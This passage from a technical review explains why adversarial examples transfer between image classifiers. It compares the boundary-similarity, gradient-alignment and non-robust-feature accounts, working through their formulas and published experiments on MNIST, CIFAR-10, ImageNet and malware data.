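Somepalli and colleagues also varied the width of a ResNet-18 after giving 20% of its training images wrong labels. When the network was only just wide enough to fit the training data, its regions broke up into many small fragments, and the fragments differed from run to run. Much narrower and much wider networks had fewer fragments, and their regions agreed more between runs.

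None of this measures transfer. The planes run between real images, so they resemble Tramèr and colleagues' legitimate direction more than their adversarial one. Adversarial perturbations are also far shorter than the distance between two images, so two networks could agree on most of a plane and still differ close to each image, where attacks operate.

### Boundaries that tilt towards the data

Similar boundaries would make transfer likely, but that doesn't explain why the boundaries would be similar or why they would pass so close to the data. Tanay and Griffin (2016) addressed the second question in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. They rejected the linearity account because some linear classifiers have no adversarial examples. They also pointed out that an ordinary image's score grows with the number of inputs just as the perturbation's effect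 does. When they enlarged MNIST digits from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, the perturbations that fooled a linear classifier looked just as large as before.

Their own explanation is that a boundary can separate two classes well and still lean over until it almost touches them. Suppose the boundary of a linear classifier passes through the midpoint between the two class means, which are a distance $D$ apart. Let $b$ be the unit vector from one mean to the other, and $z$ a unit vector perpendicular to it. Tilting the classifier by an angle $\delta$ gives it the weights

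$$c = \cos(\delta)\, b + \sin(\delta)\, z$$

The distance from each class mean to the boundary is then $\tfrac{D}{2}\cos\delta$, which shrinks to zero as $\delta$ approaches a right angle. If the images do not vary at all along $z$, tilting multiplies every score by the same positive number and changes no answers. If they vary a little, few answers change. For normally distributed data with variance $v_z$ along $z$ and $v_\perp$ along the other axis, tilting from $\theta_1$ to $\theta_2$ changes this share of the answers:

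$$\frac{1}{\pi}\left[\arctan\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{v_z}{v_\perp}}\,\tan\theta\right)\right]_{\theta_1}^{\theta_2}$$

When $v_z$ is a millionth of $v_\perp$, tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes only 0.2% of the answers but brings it about six times closer to the class means.

A toy experiment by Tanay and Griffin showed what can cause such a tilt. The left half of each image was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. A support vector machine learned to use only the right half, and moving an image to its boundary meant turning that half grey, which a person would notice. Tanay and Griffin then replaced 5% of the images with pure noise. With regularisation, which limits how closely a model fits its training data, the boundary tilted by about 3% of a right angle. Without it, the machine fitted every noise image, its boundary tilted by 97% of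 a right angle, and barely visible perturbations could fool it. On MNIST's 3s and 7s, weaker regularisation also increased the tilt, and past a certain point the extra tilt only increased the test error.

Some tilts improve accuracy, while others only fit noise in the training set. Tanay and Griffin guess that deep networks suffer from the second kind. They do not discuss transfer, but a tilt that improves accuracy reflects a real pattern in the data, so all accurate models should share it, and examples that exploit it should transfer. A tilt that fits noise depends on the particular training images. If two models trained on separate images each tilt in a random direction among, say, 400 directions of low variance, the cosine of the angle between the tilts will typically be about $1/\sqrt{400}$, or 0.05. A perturbation along the first model's tilt would affect the second model about a twentieth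 as much as the first.

The overfitting hypothesis is hard to reconcile with the 2013 MNIST experiment, in which scaled-up perturbations often transferred between networks that shared no training images. At least part of the boundary's tilt must be common to both networks.

### Boundaries that cling to the data

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, offer a reason why different networks end up with the same boundary. Natural images fill only a tiny part of the input space. They lie on or near a manifold, a surface with perhaps a tenth or a hundredth as many dimensions as that space.

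This surface is like a flat sheet halfway up a box, with cats and dogs scattered across it. Shamir and colleagues argue that training pulls the boundary almost flat against the sheet, rather than forming a vertical wall that winds between the two groups. In their account, training then presses shallow dimples into the boundary, so that it passes just below each cat and just above each dog. An attack pushes a cat a tiny distance straight down, off the sheet and through the boundary. The perturbation looks like noise because it does not move the cat towards any real dog.

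A vertical wall can take many routes that are about equally good, since passing a cluster on one side makes it harder to fit others. Dimples do not interfere with each other, so Shamir and colleagues expect there to be a single best shape, which training will reach from any random start. They also expect the boundaries of different architectures to nearly coincide with the sheet, though the boundaries may differ far from it.

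In a later version of the paper, Shamir and colleagues tracked a ResNet-50 during training on CIFAR-10. The average distance from test images to the boundary fell in the first few epochs and then fluctuated, as their model predicts, although it was already small at the start.

They also predict that adversarial training mostly deepens the dimples, so a somewhat longer step in the same direction still fools the model. That fits Tramèr and colleagues' measurements, in which the gap rose only from 0.32 to 0.63.

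The model does not yet explain transfer, which the same later version lists as its main open problem. Two networks can fit the model without sharing adversarial examples. Suppose one network's boundary passes below the cats and above the dogs. A second network could have the mirror-image boundary, above the cats and below the dogs. The two networks would agree on every real image, and their boundaries would stay equally close to the sheet. But pushing a cat image down would make the first network misclassify it and the second more confident that it is a cat.

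The problem is worse for real inputs, because there are thousands of directions off the manifold instead of just up and down. Two boundaries can both pass very close to an image but in perpendicular directions, so a step across one gets no nearer to the other. For examples to transfer, the networks' boundaries must also leave the manifold in the same direction. Shamir and colleagues hope to explain transfer by a shape common to all networks, but if the manifold is a flat sheet, that shape doesn't favor either side. Slight differences in how real images of cats and dogs deviate from the sheet might lead networks to the same side.

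### An explanation or a restatement?

Katzir and Elovici, in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, argue that transfer depends only on decision boundaries. An adversarial example fools a model, whether the surrogate or the target, if and only if it and the original image lie on opposite sides of one of that model's boundaries. Architecture, training data and gradient smoothness matter only through their effect on where the boundaries are and which example the attack finds.

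They use the argument to answer two objections to boundary similarity. The first is that similarity is symmetrical, but transfer rates change when surrogate and target swap roles. If two models' boundaries lie at distances of 1 and 3 from an input along the same line, the gap between them is 2 in either direction. Yet an example just past the nearer boundary fools only one model, while an example just past the farther boundary fools both. The second objection is that similar models should give the same wrong class, yet targeted and untargeted transfer rates differ. Liu and colleagues' maps show how models can be similar and still have different rates, since the networks there share the edge of the correct region but assign different classes beyond it.

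The if-and-only-if statement is correct, but it is true of any two classifiers, including pairs between which no adversarial examples transfer. Tramèr and colleagues built such a pair using MNIST's 3s and 7s. They started with a linear and a quadratic model, both over 98% accurate, and adversarial examples made against either one fooled the other more than 60% of the time. They then gave two centre pixels opposite signs in every 3 and matching signs in every 7. A linear model cannot use this difference, but a quadratic model can identify the digit by multiplying the two pixels. Both models remained vulnerable to small perturbations, but perturbations made against one no longer fooled the other. Katzir and Elovici's statement holds for both the original and the altered digits, so it cannot explain why transfer disappeared. The explanation is that the models had learned to rely on different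 features, which separated their boundaries.

According to Katzir and Elovici, a model's boundary depends on the training data, the learning algorithm and, where data are sparse, the random initial weights. To test the effect of the initial weights, they built adversarial examples against one network, the surrogate, and tried them on 100 others that differed only in those weights. Their attack leaves its examples very close to the surrogate's boundary. On average, an example changed the answer of 8% of the target networks on MNIST and 36% on CIFAR-10.

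If a target's boundary were equally likely to fall just in front of the surrogate's or just behind it, about half of the targets should have changed their answers. The figures were lower, which suggests that the attack finds places where the surrogate's boundary is unusually close to the image, as with the hole in VGG-16's map. Boundaries may therefore agree fairly well overall but less well in the places that attacks find, which would explain why examples transfer better when they go well past the surrogate's boundary.

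The same MNIST examples changed the answers of random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, 74% of the time. The forests' boundaries are probably so close to the data that almost any perturbation of that size crosses one. They are unlikely to resemble the surrogate's boundaries more than those of an identically built network do. A high transfer rate is therefore weak evidence that two models' boundaries are similar, unless the experimenter also measures how easily perturbations in other directions change the target's answer.

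To be testable, the boundary account needs a reason why the boundaries are close and a measure of closeness that doesn't come from transfer. Somepalli and colleagues' scores could be that measure. If the planes used for those scores reflect what happens near the images, adversarial examples should transfer better between two WideResNets than between two MLP-Mixers, provided the targets are equally easy to fool and the perturbations are of equal length. Transfer should also drop between networks that are only just wide enough to fit noisy training labels, because their boundaries change from run to run. If transfer between those networks stayed high, similar boundaries at the scale of those planes could not be what makes examples transfer.

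## The gradient-alignment account: attacks transfer when input gradients point the same way

The gradient-alignment account compares the directions in which two models' losses rise fastest from the original image, whereas the boundary account compares where the models change their answers. An attack on the surrogate follows the surrogate's input gradient, so it should raise the target model's loss to the extent that the target's gradient points the same way. Gradient alignment is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

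### How much of an attack carries over

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* derives the role of this cosine in three steps. Let $g$ be the target model's input gradient at $x$, and $\hat g$ the surrogate's. First, treat the target model's loss $J$ as a flat slope under a perturbation $\delta$, as the one-step attack does:

$$J(x+\delta, y) \approx J(x, y) + \delta^\top g$$

Second, the attacker does not know $g$, and so uses the one-step L2 attack on the surrogate:

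$$\hat\delta = \epsilon\, \frac{\hat g}{\lVert \hat g \rVert_2}$$

Third, put this perturbation into the first formula. The target model's loss rises by

$$\Delta J = \epsilon\, \frac{\hat g^\top g}{\lVert \hat g \rVert_2} = \epsilon\, \lVert g \rVert_2\, R, \qquad R = \frac{\hat g^\top g}{\lVert \hat g \rVert_2 \lVert g \rVert_2}$$

where $R$ is the gradient alignment. A direct attack on the target model has an $R$ of 1 and raises the loss by $\epsilon \lVert g \rVert_2$, so $R$ is the fraction of a direct attack's effect that survives transfer. With a budget of 1, a target gradient of length 4 and an $R$ of 0.3, the loss rises by 1.2, against 4 for a direct attack. To match the direct attack, the transferred perturbation would have to be 3.3 times as long, assuming the slope stays the same that far out.

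An attack can raise a model's loss without making its answer wrong. In the two-class tasks of *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, the loss is minus the score for the correct class, and the answer becomes wrong when that score drops below zero. In the example, the transferred attack fools the target model on inputs whose score starts below 1.2, while the direct attack fools it on inputs whose score starts below 4.

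Under an L-infinity budget of $\epsilon$, the surrogate's best perturbation is $\epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\hat g)$, where $\hat g$ is the surrogate's input gradient. This perturbation raises the target model's loss by $\epsilon\, g^\top \mathrm{sign}(\hat g)$, where $g$ is the target's input gradient, while a direct attack raises it by $\epsilon \lVert g \rVert_1$. The ratio of the two increases depends on how often the signs of the gradients match, with each input coordinate weighted by the size of its entry in $g$. If the signs match on a share $p$ of the total weight, the transferred attack keeps a fraction $2p - 1$ of the direct attack's effect. Keeping 0.3 of the effect requires the signs to match on 65% of the weight.

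The rise in loss depends on the length of the target model's gradient but not the surrogate's, which cancels out of the formula. Transfer can therefore be asymmetrical even though the cosine is symmetrical. If the surrogate in the example has a gradient of length 2 and the two models swap roles, the rise falls from 1.2 to 0.6. This answers the symmetry objection, which the boundary account also faced. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018) raised it in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* after finding that iterative attacks built on DenseNet-121 fooled VGG-13 58.7% of the time, while attacks in the other direction succeeded only 15.9% of the time. Adam, Smirnov and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization*, also explain asymmetry by differences in gradient length. A longer gradient in VGG-13 would produce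 the imbalance that Wu and colleagues saw, but so would an unusually noisy VGG-13 gradient, because it would be a poor guide for attacks.

### Size, alignment and variability

The derivation leads to three measurements, which the experimenters averaged over many inputs:

- Gradient size, $S$, is the length of the target model's input gradient. The norm depends on the budget: L2 for an L2 budget, L1 for an L-infinity budget, and the largest single entry for an L1 budget.
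- Gradient alignment, $R$, is the cosine defined above.
- Loss variability, $V$, is the variance of the surrogate's loss at a fixed input when the surrogate is retrained on fresh samples $\mathcal{D}$ of the same kind of data: $V = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[J^2] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[J]^2$.

Variability does not appear in the formula for $\Delta J$. The argument for including it is that an attack climbs to a peak of the surrogate's loss, and if the peaks move whenever the training data change, the target probably has no peak in the same place. Size and variability can be compared only between models trained with the same algorithm, whereas alignment can rank any set of surrogates against one target.

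### Tests on digits and malware

The first test used MNIST's 8s and 9s, with perturbations of up to 5 in L2 norm. The surrogate and target models learned from separate sets of 5,900 images each. The models were linear support vector machines, support vector machines with a curved (RBF) boundary, logistic regression, ridge classifiers, small fully connected networks and random forests. Each type had a high-complexity version, with little or no regularisation, and a low-complexity version, with more. Random forests have no useful input gradient, so they served only as targets.

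The second test used the DREBIN malware data with an L1 budget. The attacker could add up to 30 of 5,000 yes-or-no features to a malicious program but could not remove any, so that the program would keep working.

For every algorithm with gradients, the high-complexity version had larger input gradients on MNIST and made more errors under direct attack. Low-complexity versions were better surrogates. Each algorithm's two versions were compared over ten repetitions. On MNIST every comparison had a p-value below 0.01, which in a two-sided binomial test means that all ten repetitions agreed. The same was true on DREBIN, except that logistic regression and the neural network as surrogates had p-values of 0.02, meaning that nine of the ten agreed. Consistent with this pattern, attacks from surrogates with a higher variability measure $V$ transferred worse. Gradient size was less useful for comparing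 vulnerability across algorithms, since the high-complexity logistic regression had the largest gradients but was not the easiest model to fool.

Alignment correlated significantly with the similarity between the perturbation built on the surrogate and the one built directly on the target model. This result is close to circular, because the attack builds its perturbations from gradients. Alignment also correlated significantly with the target model's error under the transferred attack divided by its error under a direct attack, which is the quantity that $R$ should predict. This second correlation is good evidence for the formula, but the test conditions were favourable. Three of the five kinds of model with gradients were linear, and the first step of the derivation is exact for a linear score.

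Transfer can also happen without gradient alignment, as it does with random forests. Attacks from most surrogates fooled them on MNIST, even at small perturbation budgets. In one tree, a single test checked whether a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. An L2 attack changes nearly every pixel a little, so it is likely to cross a threshold like this on every path through a tree. On DREBIN, where the attack changed only a few features, the forests were much more robust.

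*Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (2026) reports a similar case, in which attacks affected two kernel machines although gradient alignment with them was no better than random. Across all pairs of different models, the rank correlation between alignment and damage was only 0.20 (p = 0.70). The paper attributes this to an artifact in how its surrogate was fitted, so the result is weak evidence against the account.

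### Nearly perpendicular gradients on ImageNet

A more serious problem comes from Liu and colleagues, whose maps of ImageNet networks appeared in the boundary account. They averaged the cosine between input gradients over 100 photographs for each pair of five networks. The averages ranged from 0.01, between GoogLeNet and each of the three ResNets, to 0.04, between ResNet-152 and ResNet-101. The team described the gradients as orthogonal. Yet when they took a single step along one network's gradient, 75% to 93% of the resulting images fooled each of the other networks. Random noise of about the same size fooled the networks on only 14% to 33% of the images.

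These cosines are small, but they are not what chance would produce. As *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* explains, two random directions in $n$ dimensions have a typical cosine of $1/\sqrt{n}$. For an image of 150,528 numbers,

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{150{,}528}} \approx 0.0026$$

so a cosine of 0.05 looks like zero but is about 19 times the chance level. Liu and colleagues' figures are 4 to 16 times that level. Averaging makes them more convincing still, because chance cosines are as often negative as positive and mostly cancel. The average of 100 of them would typically be about 0.00026, some 40 times smaller than the lowest figure in the study. Real gradients vary less freely than random directions do, so unrelated networks might show larger cosines than 0.0026 on a single image, but there is no reason why these should nearly always come out positive.

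An alignment of 0.01 to 0.04 might be enough to account for the transfer, because the perturbations were large. Their root-mean-square size was about 23.5 on the 0-to-255 scale. With pixel values from 0 to 1, that is an L2 distance of about 36, or seven times the L2 budget of 5 in the benchmark described earlier. Multiplying 23.5 by the cosines gives a component of 0.2 to 0.9 along the target model's own gradient. An iterative attack with a root-mean-square size of 1.2 to 1.6 fooled its own surrogate on all 100 images. The component along the target's gradient is between a fifth and three-quarters of the size that was enough for every image in that attack, and many images probably needed less.

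So the formula gets the order of magnitude about right. It also fits the results for those small iterative perturbations, which fooled other networks at most 16% of the time. Attacks can transfer often despite nearly perpendicular gradients largely because a tiny cosine is enough if the perturbation is large.

The details fit this account less well. ResNet-152's adversarial examples fooled ResNet-101 on 87% of images and GoogLeNet on 88%, although the cosine with ResNet-152's gradient was 0.04 for ResNet-101 and only 0.01 for GoogLeNet. GoogLeNet also made the most errors on noisy images, so it is easier to disturb, and a larger gradient could compensate for its poorer alignment. But noise has almost no component along any network's gradient, and it still fooled GoogLeNet on a third of the images. At this perturbation size, something other than the gradient at the original image must be contributing.

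Liu and colleagues' photograph of an anemone fish gives a hint of what that might be. A step against VGG-16's gradient should make the network more confident in the label "anemone fish". It does over a short distance, but farther out the predicted label changes, and it changes sooner than it does along a random direction. If a network misclassifies the image after a large enough step either way along a line, the loss must curve upwards along that line. Different networks may share such directions of strong curvature even when their gradients point in different directions, in which case the cosine between their gradients at the original image would miss part of why they make similar mistakes.

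### What happens along the path

An iterative attack uses the gradient at the original image only for its first step, so transfer also depends on how well the two models' gradients align at each later point the attack reaches. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay*, tracked this alignment for ten pairs of VGG-19 networks and found that, after the first few steps, the surrogate's and target's gradients grew steadily less alike. They suggest this happens because the attack makes the surrogate's answer more wrong than the target's. The gradient of the loss depends on how wrong the answer is and which wrong classes it favours, so the gradients diverge and the next step suits the target even less.

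They supported this explanation with an intervention. At each step of the attack, they computed the surrogate's gradient but took one part of the calculation from the target model, either the pattern of active ReLUs or the gradient of the loss with respect to the class scores. Either replacement clearly improved transfer. A real attacker could not do this, but the result is better evidence than a correlation because both models stay the same and only the agreement of their gradients changes.

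*The Scissors Effect* (Jiang and Chen, 2026) measured alignment on individual ImageNet images both at the original image and averaged over the attack's ten steps. It tested whether either measure could distinguish the images whose outcome changed when the attack used a common trick, randomly resizing the image at each step. Alignment at the original image could not do so for any of eight pairs of models. Average alignment over the ten steps could for all eight, though the correlation was modest, with a median of 0.22, or about 5% of the variation.

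Jiang and Chen also found that a single gradient is unstable. When they added random changes of about 1/255 to an image, the average cosine between the old and new gradients was only 0.64 for ResNet-50 and 0.36 for a Swin transformer. It was 0.98 or more for adversarially trained networks, which may help to explain why attacks made on slightly robust surrogates transfer better. If an ordinary network's gradient changes this much when the image moves by a fraction of the perturbation budget, a low cosine between two networks' gradients partly reflects noise in each.

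That noise matters for how one reads Liu and colleagues' figures. Suppose that each of two gradients is the sum of a shared part, which supplies 2% of its squared length, and a part peculiar to that network. If the peculiar parts are unrelated, the cosine is 0.02. Now suppose the attacker averages the surrogate's gradient over many points near the image, which removes 90% of the squared length of the surrogate's peculiar part. Its cosine with the target model's gradient becomes

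$$\frac{0.02}{\sqrt{0.02 + 0.098}} \approx 0.058$$

which is almost three times as high, although neither network has changed. Wu and colleagues tried this kind of averaging on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and found that it made attacks transfer better, as the account predicts.

According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), a cosine taken over the whole image is a poor measure of whether two adversarially trained networks are sensitive in the same places, because their gradients are close to zero at many pixels.

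### Why perpendicular gradients do not prevent transfer

If alignment causes transfer, training two networks to have perpendicular gradients should stop it, but Adam and colleagues showed why this is a weak defence. When two gradients are perpendicular and equally long, a step along their sum is at 45 degrees to both, giving a cosine of 0.71 with each. An attacker who knows both networks can therefore fool them both with a perturbation only 41% longer than one network alone would require. (Adam and colleagues say it must be twice as long, because they average the two gradients without correcting for the shorter length of the average.) An attacker with only the surrogate cannot identify this direction from the gradient at the image, but an iterative attack may still happen to move along it.

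*TRS* (2021), which proposes a way of training ensembles whose members do not share adversarial examples, proves bounds on targeted transfer that combine alignment with smoothness. It calls a model $\beta$-smooth if moving the input by a distance $d$ changes the gradient of the loss by at most $\beta d$. A linear loss has a $\beta$ of zero. Let $\bar S$ be the highest cosine between the two models' gradients at any input and for any label. The probability of transfer is then at most

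$$\frac{\xi_F + \xi_G}{\ell_{\min} - \epsilon B\left(1 + \sqrt{\tfrac{1+\bar S}{2}}\right) - \beta\epsilon^2}$$

$\xi_F$ and $\xi_G$ are the two models' average losses on clean inputs, $B$ is the greatest length of either gradient, and $\ell_{\min}$ is the lowest loss that either model assigns to the attacker's chosen class on any clean input. The square root is the cosine of half the angle between the gradients, which is the highest cosine similarity that a single direction can have with both at once. It is the same 0.71 when the gradients are perpendicular.

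Suppose, for illustration, that each average loss is 0.2, $\ell_{\min}$ is 10, $\epsilon$ is 1, $B$ is 3 and $\beta$ is 0.5. The probability of transfer is then at most 9% if the gradients are perpendicular and 11% if they point the same way. If the gradients are perpendicular but $\beta$ is 3, the limit rises to 21%. In this example, making the models less smooth raises the limit more than perfectly aligning their gradients does, because gradients that are perpendicular at the image can turn towards each other a short distance away.

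There is also a lower bound, of the form $C - k\sqrt{1 - \underline{S}}$, where $\underline{S}$ is the lowest cosine at any input. The amount of transfer it guarantees rises as alignment improves and falls as the models become less smooth. Neither bound is much use for predicting a measured rate, because both depend on the most extreme input rather than the average one. The upper bound also fails if either model gives the chosen class a high probability on even one clean input.

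The experiments in *TRS* fit the theory fairly well. One ensemble was trained with a penalty on the cosine between its members' gradients but no penalty for lack of smoothness. On CIFAR-10, it classified 56.1% of images correctly under a one-step L-infinity attack with a budget of 0.02, compared with 44.2% for an ensemble trained with both penalties. Under a 50-step attack with half that budget, its accuracy fell to 0.0%, while the other ensemble's was 50.5%. Perpendicular gradients at the image seem to protect against an attack that uses only those gradients, but not against one that recomputes gradients at each step.

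The MNIST results support only the second half of that reading, because there the ensemble without the smoothness penalty also did worse under one-step attacks. The attacks also target the whole ensemble directly, and the smoothness penalty shrinks the members' gradients. Smaller gradients make each member harder to fool by itself, so not all of the improvement comes from reduced transfer.

### When gradients start to align

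Two networks with random starting weights have unrelated gradients. *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* measured how soon this changes. Two fully connected networks learned to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, using different batches of 128 images. The average angle between their adversarial perturbations for the same test image was almost 90 degrees before training and below 40 degrees after one training step. At that point both networks still had chance accuracy (50%), which did not begin to improve until the third step for one network and the tenth for the other.

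The proposed cause lies in the first layer, where each unit has one weight for every input. After one training step, the changes to these sets of weights were similar between units and even between networks, with an average angle of about 74 degrees between them, compared with 89 expected by chance. Perturbations then partly align with the weights. The paper does not explain why different images should produce similar changes, but a likely reason is that each change is a weighted sum of the images in the batch, and photographs have a lot in common whatever they show. The effect was stronger with the Adam optimiser, whose first step changes nearly every weight by the same amount, however small its gradient.

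The measurement is seriously limited because the paper replaced every angle above 90 degrees with 180 minus that angle, since some of the perturbations pointed in opposing directions. An angle of 140 degrees therefore counts as 40, although a perturbation that far off would make the second network more confident in the right answer. The result shows that the two networks quickly become sensitive along the same line, which is necessary for high alignment but does not guarantee transfer.

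Early training steps may have lasting effects. When pairs of convolutional networks learned to separate aeroplanes from cars, learning rates of 0.01 and 0.0001 led to about the same final accuracy but very different angles between the networks' perturbations. The paper suggests that large early updates push both networks towards similar solutions.

The gradient-alignment account does not explain why separately trained networks have aligned gradients, because its formula takes $R$ as given. The formula would work equally well if the networks shared a linear function, relied on the same patterns in the data, or had merely been shifted in the same direction by their first few updates. The learning-rate result suggests that the data cannot be the only cause, because both pairs of networks learned the same task about equally well. But common patterns in the data would explain why alignment persists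 between models that share no training examples.

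## The shared-feature accounts: non-robust features and superposition

Two further accounts try to explain the similar input gradients of separately trained models by the features those models learn. According to the non-robust features account, the data contain patterns that predict the label but are easy to reverse, and accurate models all learn to use them. According to the superposition account, networks represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap, and networks trained on similar data develop similar overlaps.

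### Patterns that are predictive but easy to reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that models are vulnerable because they have learned something true about the data. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, such as how furry an image looks, and scale it to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, for some $\rho$ above zero:

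$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho$$

It is robust if it still correlates with the label, for some $\gamma$ above zero, after an attacker has chosen the worst allowed perturbation $\delta$ for each input:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second even when $\gamma$ is zero. The attacker can therefore make the feature point to the wrong class on average, rather than just hide it.

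Suppose each input consists of two independent, normally distributed numbers. The first averages 2 in one class and −2 in the other, with a standard deviation of 2. The second averages 0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Once scaled, both are equally useful, with a correlation of 0.71 with the class. But if an attacker can move either number by 0.2, the first number's correlation drops only to 0.64, while the second's becomes −0.71.

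Ordinary training has no reason to prefer the first number. Ilyas and colleagues analysed normally distributed data like these, for which the best classifier weights each number by its mean divided by its variance. Here the weights are 0.5 and 10, and an average input from the first class scores

$$0.5 \times 2 + 10 \times 0.1 = 2$$

Lowering the second number by 0.2 brings this score to zero, the boundary. A classifier that used only the first number would need a shift of 2 to reach its boundary, but its accuracy would be 84% instead of 92%.

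Attacks would also transfer in this example, because two models trained on separate large samples would estimate nearly the same means and variances, learn nearly the same weights, and fail under the same shift of 0.2. The heavy weight on a direction in which the data hardly vary is the kind of tilt Tanay and Griffin described. They suspected that the tilt in deep networks comes from fitting noise in the training set, whereas the tilt here improves accuracy on new data.

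### Learning from wrongly labelled images

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real perturbations contain such patterns by using them as training data. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way, then gave each training image a target class and perturbed the image, within an L2 budget of 0.5, until the network assigned it to that class. They labelled each perturbed image with its target class, so a picture that still looked like a dog to a person might be labelled "frog". They then trained a new network from scratch on these images and tested it on clean, correctly labelled ones.

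They chose the targets either at random or by a fixed rule that assigned each class to the next one in the list. They also repeated the experiment with a budget of 3 on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones.

| Training set | Clean test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Clean test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
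| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The CIFAR-10 figures are easier to interpret because its ten classes are equally common, so guessing gives 10% accuracy, whereas 118 of the 203 original ImageNet classes in Restricted ImageNet are dogs.

The fixed rule is the more demanding test. With random targets, a perturbation might make an image look very slightly more like its target, and a network could learn from that resemblance. Gabriel Goh found that such leakage does provide a small amount of accuracy. Under the fixed rule, a network that learned from the visible shapes would learn to call dogs frogs and would get clean test images wrong. The new network gave the correct class for 43.7% of clean test images and the next class in the list for only 16.2%, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur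 in unperturbed images of the target class.

A control supports this reading. When the perturbations came from an adversarially trained network, the new network predicted the correct class only 5.8% of the time and the next class 65.5% of the time. The robust network's perturbations contained few features that were both faint and predictive, so the new network relied on the visible shapes instead.

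The result is hard to reconcile with the view that adversarial perturbations exploit only accidents of one training run. If they did, a new network could learn to recognise those accidents, but this would not help it classify clean photographs. However, the experiment shows only that the perturbations contain some predictive information. A network can learn a weak signal that recurs across tens of thousands of images, so the predictive part of the perturbations may not be the main reason they fooled the first network.

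### How well an architecture learns the patterns, and how often it is fooled

Ilyas and colleagues argue that adversarial examples transfer because non-robust features belong to the data distribution. Classifiers trained on independent samples from one distribution will probably learn similar non-robust features, and a perturbation that reverses those features in one classifier will reverse them in the others. This explains why, in 2013 experiments, perturbations transferred between MNIST networks that shared no training images. It also gives a reason for the nearby boundaries and aligned gradients that the other accounts describe.

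They tested the explanation by comparing architectures. If an architecture readily learns the non-robust features that a ResNet-50 uses, it should do well when trained on the ResNet-50's perturbed and relabelled images. An ordinary model of that architecture should also be easy to fool with examples built against the ResNet-50. They therefore measured two things for each of five architectures:

- the clean test accuracy of a model trained on the relabelled CIFAR-10 images, with the next class as target
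- the rate at which the ResNet-50's adversarial examples caused any wrong answer in a model of that architecture trained on ordinary data

The architectures were VGG-16, Inception-v3, ResNet-18, DenseNet and ResNet-50. In Ilyas and colleagues' plot, the axes run from 25% to 50% for test accuracy and from 60% to 100% for transfer success. Architectures that learned more from the relabelled images were also fooled more often. The relationship also appeared when they used targeted attacks and counted only cases in which the second model gave the attacker's chosen class. The targeted version is the better test, because a perturbation that contains features of the frog class should make the second model answer "frog" rather than just any wrong class.

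The plot has only five points, all from one surrogate architecture, and one of the five is that same architecture. An architecture might also score low on both measures for reasons unrelated to shared features, perhaps because it learns less from any difficult dataset and is less sensitive to any small perturbation. Ruling this out would require each architecture's accuracy on another difficult dataset and its error under attacks built directly against it. Even then, the gradient-alignment account would predict much the same plot, since an architecture that easily learns to respond to the ResNet-50's perturbations will probably have gradients that point along them. So the plot is evidence that models share something learnable, but it cannot show whether that is best described as a set of features.

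Ilyas and colleagues also cite a construction by Preetum Nakkiran, in which training on perturbations designed not to transfer did not produce a good classifier. They accept that adversarial examples can have causes other than non-robust features.

### Equally fragile models that rely on different features

Tramèr and colleagues stated the hypothesis that if two models are accurate on a task and both are vulnerable to adversarial examples, examples built against one will transfer to the other. If this were true, any accurate model that resisted transferred attacks would also resist direct ones. Their altered MNIST digits, which the boundary account could not explain, are a counterexample.

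In these digits, two centre pixels have opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7, an XOR pattern. A linear model and a quadratic model trained on these digits were both still vulnerable to adversarial examples, but the examples no longer transferred between them.

If the two pixels are $a$ and $b$, and the 7s are labeled 1 and the 3s −1, the feature $f(x) = x_a x_b$ always has the same sign as the label, so it predicts the label perfectly. Under the definitions of Ilyas and colleagues, it is also non-robust, because changing the sign of one small pixel value reverses it. But if each pixel is positive as often as negative in both classes, neither pixel alone is correlated with the label. A linear model can only add weighted pixel values, so it gains nothing from the pair and still relies on the strokes of the digit. An attack on the linear model changes the strokes but not the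 product's sign, while an attack on the quadratic model changes the product and barely touches the strokes. To fool both models, an attacker has to combine the two perturbations.

This fits the feature view well, because transfer disappeared when the models relied on different features, even though both remained accurate and fragile. But it also limits the claim that models trained on the same distribution will share non-robust features. These two models had the same training data and inputs but learned different features because only one of them could represent the product. A shared distribution makes shared features likely only among models that can represent those features and learn them about equally easily.

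The example is artificial because the added pattern predicts the label perfectly, so the quadratic model needed no other feature. Natural images contain many imperfect cues, and a model that relies on one will usually rely partly on others. Real models are therefore more likely to share some features than none. Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether any real dataset produces such a clean separation between models.

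### Whether the features belong to the data or to the way of learning

A difference in training objective could separate models in the same way as a difference in what they can represent. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested this with self-supervised learning, which trains a network on images without labels. They used three kinds:

- contrastive learning, in which the network learns to give similar representations to two altered versions of one image
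- masked image modelling, in which it fills in missing patches
- diffusion, in which it removes added noise

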